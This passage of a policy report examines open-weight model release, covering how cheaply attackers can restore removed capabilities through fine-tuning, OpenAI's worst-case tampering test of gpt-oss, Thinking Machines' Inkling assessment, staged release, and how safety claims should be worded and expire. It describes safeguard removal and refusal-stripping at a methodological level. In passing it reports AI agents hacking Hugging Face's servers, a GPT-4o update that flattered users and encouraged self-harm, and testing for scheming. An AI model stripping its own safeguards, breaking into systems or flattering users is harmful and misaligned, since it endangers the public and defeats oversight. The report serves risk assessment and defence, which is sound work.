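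For the restoration cost to reach $3 million, the missing knowledge would have to cost about 15 times as much to assemble as WMDP. That may be true of some subjects, such as laboratory techniques that a few specialists know and have never written down. An attacker would have to find those specialists, which makes filtering the most promising safeguard for such knowledge. But the filter would add little to that difficulty, because knowledge that was never written down was not in the pretraining data either.

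A developer can apply the threshold without waiting for better defenses. It should strip the refusals from its own model, since somebody else will do so within hours, and treat whatever the model can then do as available to everyone. If the developer has also filtered the training data, it should try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, by rescaling weights, and by supplying facts in the prompt, and record the lowest cost at which any of these works. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. Without such a test, a developer has no restoration cost to compare with an attacker's budget and must decide whether to release the model without knowing what it can do once the safeguards are gone.

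## Deciding on release when restoration is cheap

A developer whose testers restore a behavior for less than the attacker budget can't claim to have removed it. Whether to release the model also depends on how much harm the behavior would do, and some behaviors do little even when anyone can use them. In the phishing example, restoration from open weights cost $50, far below the required $3,000. If fraudsters can already download several models that write equally good emails, one more will hardly help them. The same shortfall would matter far more in a model that could guide a novice through making a virus.

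The developer can withhold the model, offer it only through a service it controls, or publish the weights on the ground that even the fully restored model isn't dangerous enough to matter. It can later reverse only the first two choices. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company reversed after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

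Withholding a model also deprives organizations of benefits. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that organizations can train an open-weight model on their own data and run it on computers they control, usually with more say over costs than a closed model allows. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 for fear of misuse, according to the same article. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so developers can also overestimate a danger.

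To justify releasing a model, a developer needs to know what it could do after a capable attacker has modified it. Refusal rates for the released version don't measure this, although Wallace and colleagues note that earlier open-weight releases relied on them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published its own attempt at worst-case fine-tuning, which it ran on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It assumed the attacker described earlier, a skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget. OpenAI used its most effective in-house training techniques, so the simulated team probably had more expertise than most real ones.

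The first aim was to stop the model from refusing this attacker's requests. After further training, it refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The second aim was to make the model as skilled as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI compared the results with its own closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it.

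| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that specialists rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
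| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining what went wrong in experiments, using 52 procedures that experts had used but that are not online | Worse | Better than the rivals by a statistically significant amount |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

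Some of these results are less reassuring than the comparison with o3. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat an approximate expert score of 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, a skill that matters for making experiments work.

The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The main test was capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. Scores on the professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so the attacker gained nothing by removing refusals. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time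 badly or abandoning a promising approach.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create known threats. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

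The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker might do better with more varied training data, more elaborate tools, or the dangerous documents that OpenAI filtered out of pretraining. They have some evidence about the filtered documents. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for its closed model o4-mini, yet the two performed about equally well in biology. Restoring the missing text might therefore not help an attacker much, but the similar results also suggest the filtering removed little ability.

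The test covers one kind of attacker, so it doesn't show how the danger would change with a budget ten times larger or smaller. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* describes that relationship as "poorly understood" and offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on this and other safety problems.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with untouched rivals

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools allow. OpenAI's estimate of it relies on an uneven comparison because the company did not fine-tune the rival models.

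A little algebra shows when this makes the new model look riskier than it is. Let $g$ be the score that gpt-oss would reach in the hands of the assumed attacker, and $r$ the score that the best rival would reach with the same treatment. The true margin is $g - r$. The testers measured $\hat g$ and $\hat r$, each of which may be too low, so the error in their margin is

$$(\hat g - \hat r) - (g - r) = (r - \hat r) - (g - \hat g)$$

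The first bracket on the right is how much the rival model would have improved with fine-tuning. The second is the capability that OpenAI failed to elicit from its own model. If the first is larger, the test overstates the marginal risk. That seems likely here, because most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and an attacker could do both with a rival model.

The lead on TroubleshootingBench is harder to dismiss, because gpt-oss outscored the other models there even before the malicious fine-tuning. Better tools may explain part of that lead, since the other models didn't have the same ones. OpenAI would have had to give at least one of them the same tools and training to find out how much. It said it lacked the capacity to do this for every model.

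Scoring below o3 suggests that gpt-oss was not very dangerous in absolute terms. It doesn't show that publishing gpt-oss added little, because OpenAI keeps o3's weights private and can monitor its users, so an attacker can't necessarily get the same help freely from o3. A tie with Kimi K2 does suggest that publishing gpt-oss added little.

### Thinking Machines Lab's assessment of Inkling

On July 15, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and sound. Two weeks later, the lab described how it had assessed Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small.

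The company's internal tests had three parts. The first checked whether the model could recite knowledge about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly, including tasks where the model uses software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The results in all three were similar to those of other open-weight models.

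Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities. Testers also used versions with refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

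For the release decision, FAR.AI's work and the fine-tuning study matter more than tests of how the model behaves before tampering. The model card reports a score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, the harmful-request test that TamperBench also uses. Higher scores here evidently mean safer answers. All nine models in the card's comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. Hossain and colleagues made every open-weight model they attacked comply with harmful requests, so a near-perfect score before tampering is very weak evidence of what an attacker could get the model to do.

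The card's general test scores support the company's conclusion more directly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7% without tools, while the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 40.1%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the scores were 63.8% and 82.7%. An attacker who wanted the most capable open model would probably have chosen GLM 5.2. But general ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, and the card lists no audio scores for any other open model. The baseline is therefore weakest for audio, where Inkling might offer something new. Thinking Machines Lab did consider whether the model's range of inputs, ease of customization or accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use.

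Inkling's size gives little protection. According to Thinking Machines, a compressed version runs on eight H200 chips, which would cost about $24 an hour at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

The two assessments justify release differently. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was below a fixed level of danger and that it added little to existing models. Thinking Machines Lab says its decision "primarily addressed" the second point. It also found Inkling well below the most advanced models in the abilities relevant to loss of control. But for weapons and cyberattacks, its published conclusion depends on what other developers had already released.

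### How rarely developers publish these tests

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. Only gpt-oss came with a report on deliberate tampering. None of the ten families' documentation mentioned a staged release or training to resist tampering, although six families' documentation included at least a little about filtering or curating data for safety. The researchers also found no tampering tests in the documentation of several image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes.

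They caution that a developer may have run a test without reporting it. It might keep the results private to avoid advertising what its model can do. But outsiders can't give credit for a test they don't know about, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for one. Since that count, at least one more developer, Thinking Machines Lab, has reported a worst-case study, in its account of Inkling.

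Unequal comparisons are harder to avoid when so few developers publish the worst-case abilities of their models. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had each done so, OpenAI could have compared gpt-oss with those results instead of with unmodified rival models.

### Opening a model in stages

A developer that is unsure whether to publish can widen access gradually. Thinking Machines Lab proposes choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step and using what it learns to decide on the next. Its options include monitored access through an API (a connection that lets customers' software send prompts to the developer's computers), hosted fine-tuning, and early access for vetted defenders.

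Monitored access could show what people try to do with the model, and hosted fine-tuning could show what they can train it to do while the developer can still close accounts. Vetted defenders, such as security teams, can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it. A model that is too dangerous to publish now may become safer to publish as defenses improve. The company adds that the stages have to move quickly because lessons from one model soon go out of date.

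This is more a plan for future models than a description of Inkling's release. Thinking Machines' card for the July 15 release lists Inkling's weights as available for download, alongside hosted fine-tuning. Axios notes that the company's later models may not be open.

The main difficulty is that an attacker who expects the weights in three months can wait and then work unobserved. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer who offers hosted fine-tuning as a stage before release would usually leave the training data unrestricted to observe realistic misuse, and that malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. That may be true of careless customers. A trial period with little observed misuse is therefore good evidence about accidents and casual misuse, but poor evidence about the patient attackers who determine the budget to assume for an open-weights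 release. Unrestricted fine-tuning would also let any attacker who didn't want to wait restore the behavior during the trial.

For the same reason, a developer can't rely on the stages alone to show that publishing is safe. It still needs a worst-case test before the last stage, and it should decide in advance what would make it stop, since a schedule that always ends in publication only delays the risk. Delay can still be valuable if software companies use the time to fix flaws that the model has found.

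Some designs fall between a hosted service and open weights. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model so that part of it runs on the user's device and the rest stays on the developer's servers. Nobody yet knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden part, and constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. Another design would tie the model to secure hardware, which many users don't have. A third would keep the weights encrypted during use, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, and Inkling has 975 billion.

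### A series of small steps

Critics of marginal-risk reasoning worry that it approves every one of a series of small increases that together produce a dangerous model. In a hypothetical case, suppose experts consider a model dangerous if it scores above 60 on a test of weapons-related skill, and the best open model scores 40. A developer releases a model that scores 44 and truthfully says that it adds little. The next developer uses that model as the baseline and releases one that scores 48. If this continues, the sixth release scores 64, although no release has added more than four points.

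Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to high or critical levels without any single large jump, and they urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

A stricter rule would allow a release only if it added nothing, but testers can't measure differences precisely enough to apply it. Some of the gpt-oss results had margins of error of several percentage points, so each model in the invented series might look no better than the last. The models would keep getting better even though every developer honestly reported finding no difference.

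A fixed limit doesn't have this problem, because the sixth model exceeds 60 whatever the fifth one scored. The fixed baselines that OpenAI and Anthropic use for biological risk, described earlier, serve the same purpose. A developer has to set the limit before seeing the results, or it could raise the limit by four points each time as well.

### When equals are already available

Defenders of marginal-risk reasoning reply that withholding a model protects nobody if an attacker can download an equally capable one today. For a single release, this is often right. Let $h$ be the number of serious harms a year that publication would add while no equal was available, and let $T$ be the time in years until an equal appears. Withholding the model then prevents about

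$$H = hT$$

harms. If $h$ is 0.2 and an equal arrives in nine months, $H$ is 0.15. If one already exists, $T$ is zero and so is $H$, while the costs to honest users remain.

The reply depends on the alternative matching the model in the ways that matter to an attacker. Two models can get the same exam score but differ in how much they cost to run, how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make things up. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores don't capture such differences. A developer should therefore fine-tune both models in the same way and compare them on the whole harmful task, or on the closest harmless substitute.

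The value of $T$ also depends on other developers' choices. Each developer may be right that waiting achieves almost nothing because a rival is about to publish, much as each of the ten companies used the others' weak safeguards to excuse its own. But if all the developers had waited a year, attackers would have gone without the ability for that year.

For abilities that exist only in closed models, $T$ depends on how far open models lag behind. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, but that estimate comes from work published in 2024 and 2025. Scores that Thinking Machines published in July 2026 show that the gap varies widely by task. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, the best open model in the comparison scored 62.1% and the best closed one 80.0%. On Terminal-Bench the scores were closer, at 82.7% and 89.5%, and on both tests the open model GLM 5.2 beat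 Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moonshot says its newer open model, Kimi K3, still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but outperforms some leading closed models in certain categories, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

None of these scores measures weapons skill, and test points don't convert neatly into months. If the old estimate is still roughly right, a company that keeps a dangerous ability behind a hosted service gains less than a year before somebody can publish it. That's enough time to fix a lot of software, but probably not to prepare hospitals for a new kind of biological attack.

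### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's response

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that the companies accepted that these models carry "real and distinct risks". They argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let more people find and fix flaws, and give defenders tools comparable to those attackers have.

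The Hugging Face break-in supports the point about defenders. After OpenAI's agents hacked into its servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. A program for vetted defenders could have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face had already been a member, because an approval process that takes weeks would be too slow to help during a break-in.

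Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post disputing the idea that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop. He thought they were at least as likely to make this work harder. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The research on restoration cost partly supports each side. Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 models only because the developers had published the weights, and Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the most advanced. Yet years of such research have not produced a safeguard for open weights that withstands a well-funded attacker. Most of the 21 models were small, which suggests researchers can learn a lot about safeguards without access to the most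 dangerous models. The letter's case against a general ban is therefore stronger than any case it makes for publishing a particular powerful model.

### A rule for the decision

A developer can combine a fixed limit with a marginal comparison. It first sets the limit, based on how much harm the behavior could do, and then measures what its model can do after worst-case fine-tuning. It considers other developers' models in the decision only if its own model exceeds the limit.

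| Worst-case ability of the restored model | Equal already open? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the limit | Yes or no | Publish, without claiming that the behavior is removed |
| Too close to the limit to tell | Yes or no | Keep the model on a hosted service and test further |
| Above the limit | No | Withhold the weights, and offer the behavior only to vetted users, if at all |
| Above the limit | Yes | Withhold by default. Publish only if outside reviewers, after fine-tuning both models alike, agree that the release adds nothing an attacker would want |

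The last row is the most debatable. A strict defender of marginal-risk reasoning would publish, because withholding the model doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who already has the other one, while a strict critic would never publish above the limit. Outside review is a compromise, justified mainly because a developer that wants to release its model is a poor judge of whether somebody else's is just as dangerous.

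## Writing the safety claim and deciding when it expires

Whatever a developer decides about release, it has to tell other people what its safeguards achieve. Developers usually say that "the capability has been removed". Outsiders can't check this claim because it doesn't specify who might want the capability back, what access they have or what they could spend. The claim also has no date, so outsiders can't tell when it has stopped being true.

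There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the AI policy research group GovAI. The report recommends that companies publish robustness results in a standardized form, along with how often their safeguards block harmless requests.

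### A form of words

The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, proposes a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. In the first step, the developer states what its safeguards have to achieve. A short template for developers accompanies UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. A claim based on restoration cost could take this form:

> As of [date], the least our testers needed to restore [behavior] to [score] with [access level] was [money, hours and skills]. They tried [kinds of attack], using [people, time and money]. We planned for [adversary], who could spend up to [budget]. The minimum our testers found is [ratio] times that budget, and we require a margin of [number]. We will retest by [date] and withdraw this claim at once if [events].

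An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how much trouble missing details can cause. In 2025 the company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found it unusually explicit compared with most public safety cases, but it didn't define "severe harm", so they had to write their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the AI model" included the tools and memory attached to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

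That safety case was about what a model might do by itself, but a claim about restoration cost can have the same gaps. The description of the access level should specify the particular service, including its filters, account checks and any tools the model can use, because all of these affect the testers' measurements.

Rosati and colleagues recommend reporting which weights testers trained, what training method they used, how much effort they put into tuning it, and the exact form of the released weights. But a full public description of the attacks would serve as instructions, so the public claim can name just the kinds of attack and the effort spent, while outside reviewers see the details in confidence.

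### One invented model at three access levels

Suppose a developer has trained a model to stop writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Testers run the model's programs on isolated computers and count the behavior as restored when it writes working programs for at least 50 of 100 test tasks. The developer wants a threefold margin. The figures are illustrative.

| Access level | Cheapest success | Adversary and budget | Ratio of cost to budget | Verdict |
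|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 40 days of work at $1,000 a day, or $40,000 | A lone novice with $30,000 | 1.3 | Above the budget but inside the margin, so not shown to be removed |
| Hosted fine-tuning | $2,000 | A professional hacker with $10,000 | 0.2 | Suppressed |
| Open weights | $200 | A crime syndicate with $1 million | 0.0002 | Suppressed |

The 40 days match the delay in the earlier example of a project that needed 100 answers. The budgets for the hacker and the syndicate are the upper limits of two of RAND's attacker classes. The fine-tuning budget can be lower than the novice's only because this developer vets its fine-tuning customers. If anyone could sign up, the budget would have to be at least $30,000, and the ratio would fall to 0.07.

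The removal clearly fails the test for fine-tuning and open weights. Restoring the behavior from the weights would have to cost 5,000 times as much just to equal the syndicate's budget. The prompts-only result is harder to judge because the $40,000 restoration cost does exceed the $30,000 budget, and a developer might be tempted to drop the threefold margin and declare success.

A ratio of 1.3 is too small for that. The novice could afford to restore the behavior if somebody found a method that took 30 days instead of 40, or hired the same skills for $750 a day. Testers can overestimate the cost by much more. In an experiment described earlier, Rosati and colleagues made recovery about 11 times faster with cheap preparation. They had access to the model's weights, so the result is poor evidence about attacks that use only prompts. But if the ransomware testers had missed a method 11 times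 cheaper, the true cost would be about $3,600.

Pricing the work in dollars can also overstate the protection. The $1,000 a day is what an attacker would pay to hire someone, but a novice who could do the work alone would spend very little money. Even if this person took twice as long as the testers, the work would take 80 days, which is within the three months that the earlier budget allowed a novice seeking a biological weapon. A developer should therefore compare the work with the attacker's budget in both money and time, and rely on the less favorable result.

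No research establishes what the margin should be. A threefold margin would require $90,000, or 90 days of work, which covers an ordinary mistake but not an elevenfold one.

### Rewriting the vague claim

With these results, the developer could replace "the capability has been removed" with the following:

> As of October 1, 2026, the cheapest way our testers found to get working ransomware from our public service, using prompts alone, took 40 days of skilled work, which we price at $40,000. We count the behavior as restored when the model completes 50 of our 100 test tasks. Three outside teams spent a total of 300 working days trying to get past the model's refusals, our filters and our account checks. We planned for a lone novice with $30,000. Restoring the behavior through prompts costs 1.3 times that budget. We require three times, so we do not claim to have removed the behavior. Our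 testers also restored it for $2,000 through our fine-tuning service and for $200 with the weights. We will retest by November 1, 2026. We will withdraw this statement at once if anyone steals, leaks or publishes the weights, or if we open fine-tuning to customers we have not vetted.

This claim is longer and less flattering than the original sentence. If there is room for only one line, the developer could write that "our testers needed about $40,000 of work to get ransomware from the public service, and $200 with the weights." That line omits the adversary and the margin, but readers still learn that the behavior can come back and that restoring it costs far less with access to the weights.

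### What erodes a margin

Restoration tends to get cheaper after the testers finish. Falling computing prices are the most obvious reason but may not be the most important. In the earlier hypothetical bill for restoring a small model, computing made up only $800 of the $9,800 total, so halving its price would save the attacker $400.

An attacker could save far more by having an AI system do the engineering. The same bill included $6,000 for an engineer. If an AI system did that work for $600, the total would fall to $4,400. The prompts-only cost in the ransomware example is all labor, so an AI system that did half the work would cut it to about $20,000, which is below the novice's budget. A company that sells a capable coding model may be supplying this help. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises a similar concern about Google DeepMind. The company's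 safety case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, but some of those abilities make a product more useful, so the company has reasons to develop them.

Better public tools let people repeat somebody else's work without understanding it, and so do finished copies of altered models. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported finding about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately fine-tuned to have no safeguards.

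The margin can also shrink because the attacker budget rises. Clymer and colleagues point out that the parts of a harmful project that don't involve AI may get easier too. If those parts cost less, an attacker with a fixed amount of money can spend more on restoring the model.

### How long a claim lasts

A developer can estimate an expiry date if it is willing to guess how fast restoration gets cheaper. Let $C$ be the restoration cost today, $B$ the attacker budget, and $f$ the factor by which the cost falls each year. After $t$ years, restoration costs $C/f^t$. The attacker can afford it when that equals $B$, which happens after

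$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln f}$$

years. If the developer also wants to keep a margin $m$, the claim expires sooner, when the cost falls to $mB$. In that case $mB$ replaces $B$ in the formula.

| Restoration cost and budget | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million against $1 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| The same, keeping a threefold margin | 1.1 years | 8 months |
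| $40,000 against $30,000 | 3 months | 2 months |

Even a tenfold ratio of restoration cost to attacker budget therefore lasts only a year or two. Because the restoration cost falls by a constant factor each year, starting with a higher one adds less time than one might expect. Doubling it from $10 million to $20 million would extend the claim by about seven and a half months if the cost falls threefold a year, and by less than five months if it falls sixfold.

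The claim expires even sooner if the attacker's budget grows. If the budget grows by a factor $g$ each year, the denominator becomes $\ln f + \ln g$ instead of $\ln f$. If the cost falls threefold and the budget grows by 50% each year, the $10 million claim would last about 1.5 years instead of 2.1.

The threefold rate is roughly the yearly gain from better algorithms that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. Their figure is for training a language model to a fixed level of performance, and nobody has shown that restoration gets cheaper at the same rate. The cost of restoration could fall more slowly if the main expense is expert-written text, or faster if AI systems take over the labor. The sixfold rate is only an assumption about a faster decline.

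Restoration cost probably won't fall smoothly. An elevenfold drop like the one in the experiment by Rosati and colleagues would equal more than two years of decline at the threefold annual rate, and it could happen on the day somebody publishes a method. The formula is most useful for setting the latest date for a retest, but it can't guarantee that the claim will hold until then.

A developer can retest to measure how fast the restoration cost falls instead of guessing. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model and its safeguards from the first test, then gives a new team the same resources. If the cheapest restoration cost $40,000 in October and $25,000 the following April, the cost fell by a factor of 1.6 in six months, equivalent to a factor of about 2.6 per year. Some of that drop might come from a luckier or more skilled team, so the developer should treat a single pair of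 tests as a rough estimate.

### Events that void a claim at once

Some events make a claim false immediately because they give people deeper access. If someone steals or leaks the ransomware model's weights, the restoration cost falls from $40,000 to $200 for anyone who has the file. If the developer publishes the weights, the cost falls to $200 for everyone. A claim about the hosted service may still be accurate, but an attacker who has the weights has no reason to use the service.

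A new fine-tuning service has a similar effect. The $40,000 figure applies only while a person with an ordinary account can't fine-tune the model. Once any customer can fine-tune it, that person can restore the behavior for $2,000. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* counts a new fine-tuning API among the changes that matter for testing. It also lists developments outside the company, such as new software for running models as agents and new ways around safeguards.

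Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes an explicit claim that the developer will maintain or improve its safeguards. By that standard, removing a filter or relaxing identity checks also voids the safety claim. So does the publication of a universal jailbreak, at least until the developer has blocked it and tested the result.

A new version of the model needs its own measurement, even if the developer hasn't changed the safeguards. Rosati and colleagues trained a small language model on a fixed amount of material for one task and varied only when that material appeared among the other training data. The model generally recovered the task faster when the material had come later. Restoration cost can therefore depend on the order of training, and an ordinary update might change it too.

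A suspected theft is the hardest case, because the developer could take months to confirm what the thieves took. The developer should suspend the claim as soon as it has credible evidence of a theft and reinstate it only if an investigation finds that the weights were not stolen. Waiting for proof would leave the public relying on the $40,000 figure while someone might already be restoring the behavior for $200.

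*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers justify how long a safety case remains valid and explain what observed behavior would invalidate it. A developer should list these behaviors before release, when it isn't yet under pressure to explain why a particular event doesn't invalidate the case.

### Hosted models and open weights

A safety claim about a hosted model can stay valid for a long time with a small margin, provided the developer keeps testing. Clymer and colleagues call a safety case "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". Their hypothetical developer has to correct problems within a month, so its argument never has to hold for years without a check. They recommend continuous evaluations because it is hard to predict how much safeguards will weaken between occasional tests. They also suggest practicing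 the response to problems before launch.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is less definite. Its framework sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next assessment, and the company says it may test more often if its "safety buffer" becomes too small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this part of the framework at 10%, partly because the company doesn't explain what the buffer is. The evaluation also objects to waiting for a noticeable jump in ability before testing again, because by the time anyone sees the jump, it may be too large for the safeguards. The same objection applies to restoration cost, so a fixed schedule with extra tests after the events above is safer than waiting for news of a cheaper attack.

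The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models in the European Union, recognizes that it is important to keep assessing whether safeguards work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that evaluation of a safety-critical system continues after release, and cites an older criticism of "safety case shelf-ware", documents that nobody uses once they are finished. The removal claim for a hosted model becomes shelf-ware if the developer never repeats the test.

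With open weights, the developer can keep testing but can't act on the results, since nobody can recall the weights after release, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, emphasizes. If a retest shows that restoration has become affordable, the developer can only warn people and help them prepare. The original margin therefore has to last for as long as the behavior is dangerous. If that is $L$ years, the restoration cost on release day must satisfy

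$$C > mB f^{L}$$

$L$ may be short for some behaviors. Help with exploiting a particular software flaw stops being dangerous once nearly everyone has installed the patch, but help with making a known virus could stay dangerous for decades. Suppose the budget is $1 million, the margin is threefold, and the restoration cost falls to a third of its value each year. A removal that has to last one year then needs an initial restoration cost above $9 million ($1 million × 3 × 3), and one that has to last five years needs about $729 million.

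No safeguard could achieve the five-year figure for most models, because attackers can train a replacement from scratch. The published efficiency rate does apply to training from scratch, and it implies that a group with $1 million could match the earlier example's $90 million model in about four years, however well the original resists tampering. A developer that publishes such a model should say roughly when it expects the behavior to become affordable, so that hospitals, software companies and governments know how long they have to prepare.
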